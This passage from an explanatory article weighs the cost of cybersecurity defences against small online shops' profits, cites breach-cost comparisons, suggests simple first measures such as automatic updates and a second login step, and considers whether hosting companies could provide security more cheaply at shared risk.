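For most of these defences, the main expense is staff time rather than software. If they take a developer ten hours a month at $60 an hour, the monthly bill is $600. A shop with 300 monthly orders of $50 each and a 10% profit margin earns $1,500 a month, so the work would take 40% of its profit. For a shop with 2,000 monthly orders and the same order value and margin, it would take 6%. Larger shops have an advantage because the amount of work depends much more on the number of systems than on the number of customers.

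The savings that security companies advertise also come mostly from larger businesses. IBM found that breaches cost an average of $4 million at organisations using AI and automation for security, compared with $5.93 million at those without. Some of that difference is probably because organisations that can afford these tools are better run in other ways. Even the lower figure is more than three years' sales for a shop that takes 2,000 orders a month at $50 each.

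A small shop with only a few hours to spare should probably start with automatic updates, a second login step and a backup that its web server can't delete. These need little attention once set up. Insurers could help with some of the other security measures, since companies such as cysmo already sell them assessments of their customers' security, but this would help only the minority of shops that buy cyber insurance.

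Hosting companies and the makers of shop software can reach many more shops. If a host with 1,000 shops spends $200,000 a year on a team that installs updates and watches for intruders, each shop's share is $200, far less than it would pay alone. But all 1,000 shops then depend on the same team and systems, so one serious mistake could expose every shop on the same day, the kind of loss insurers find hardest to cover.
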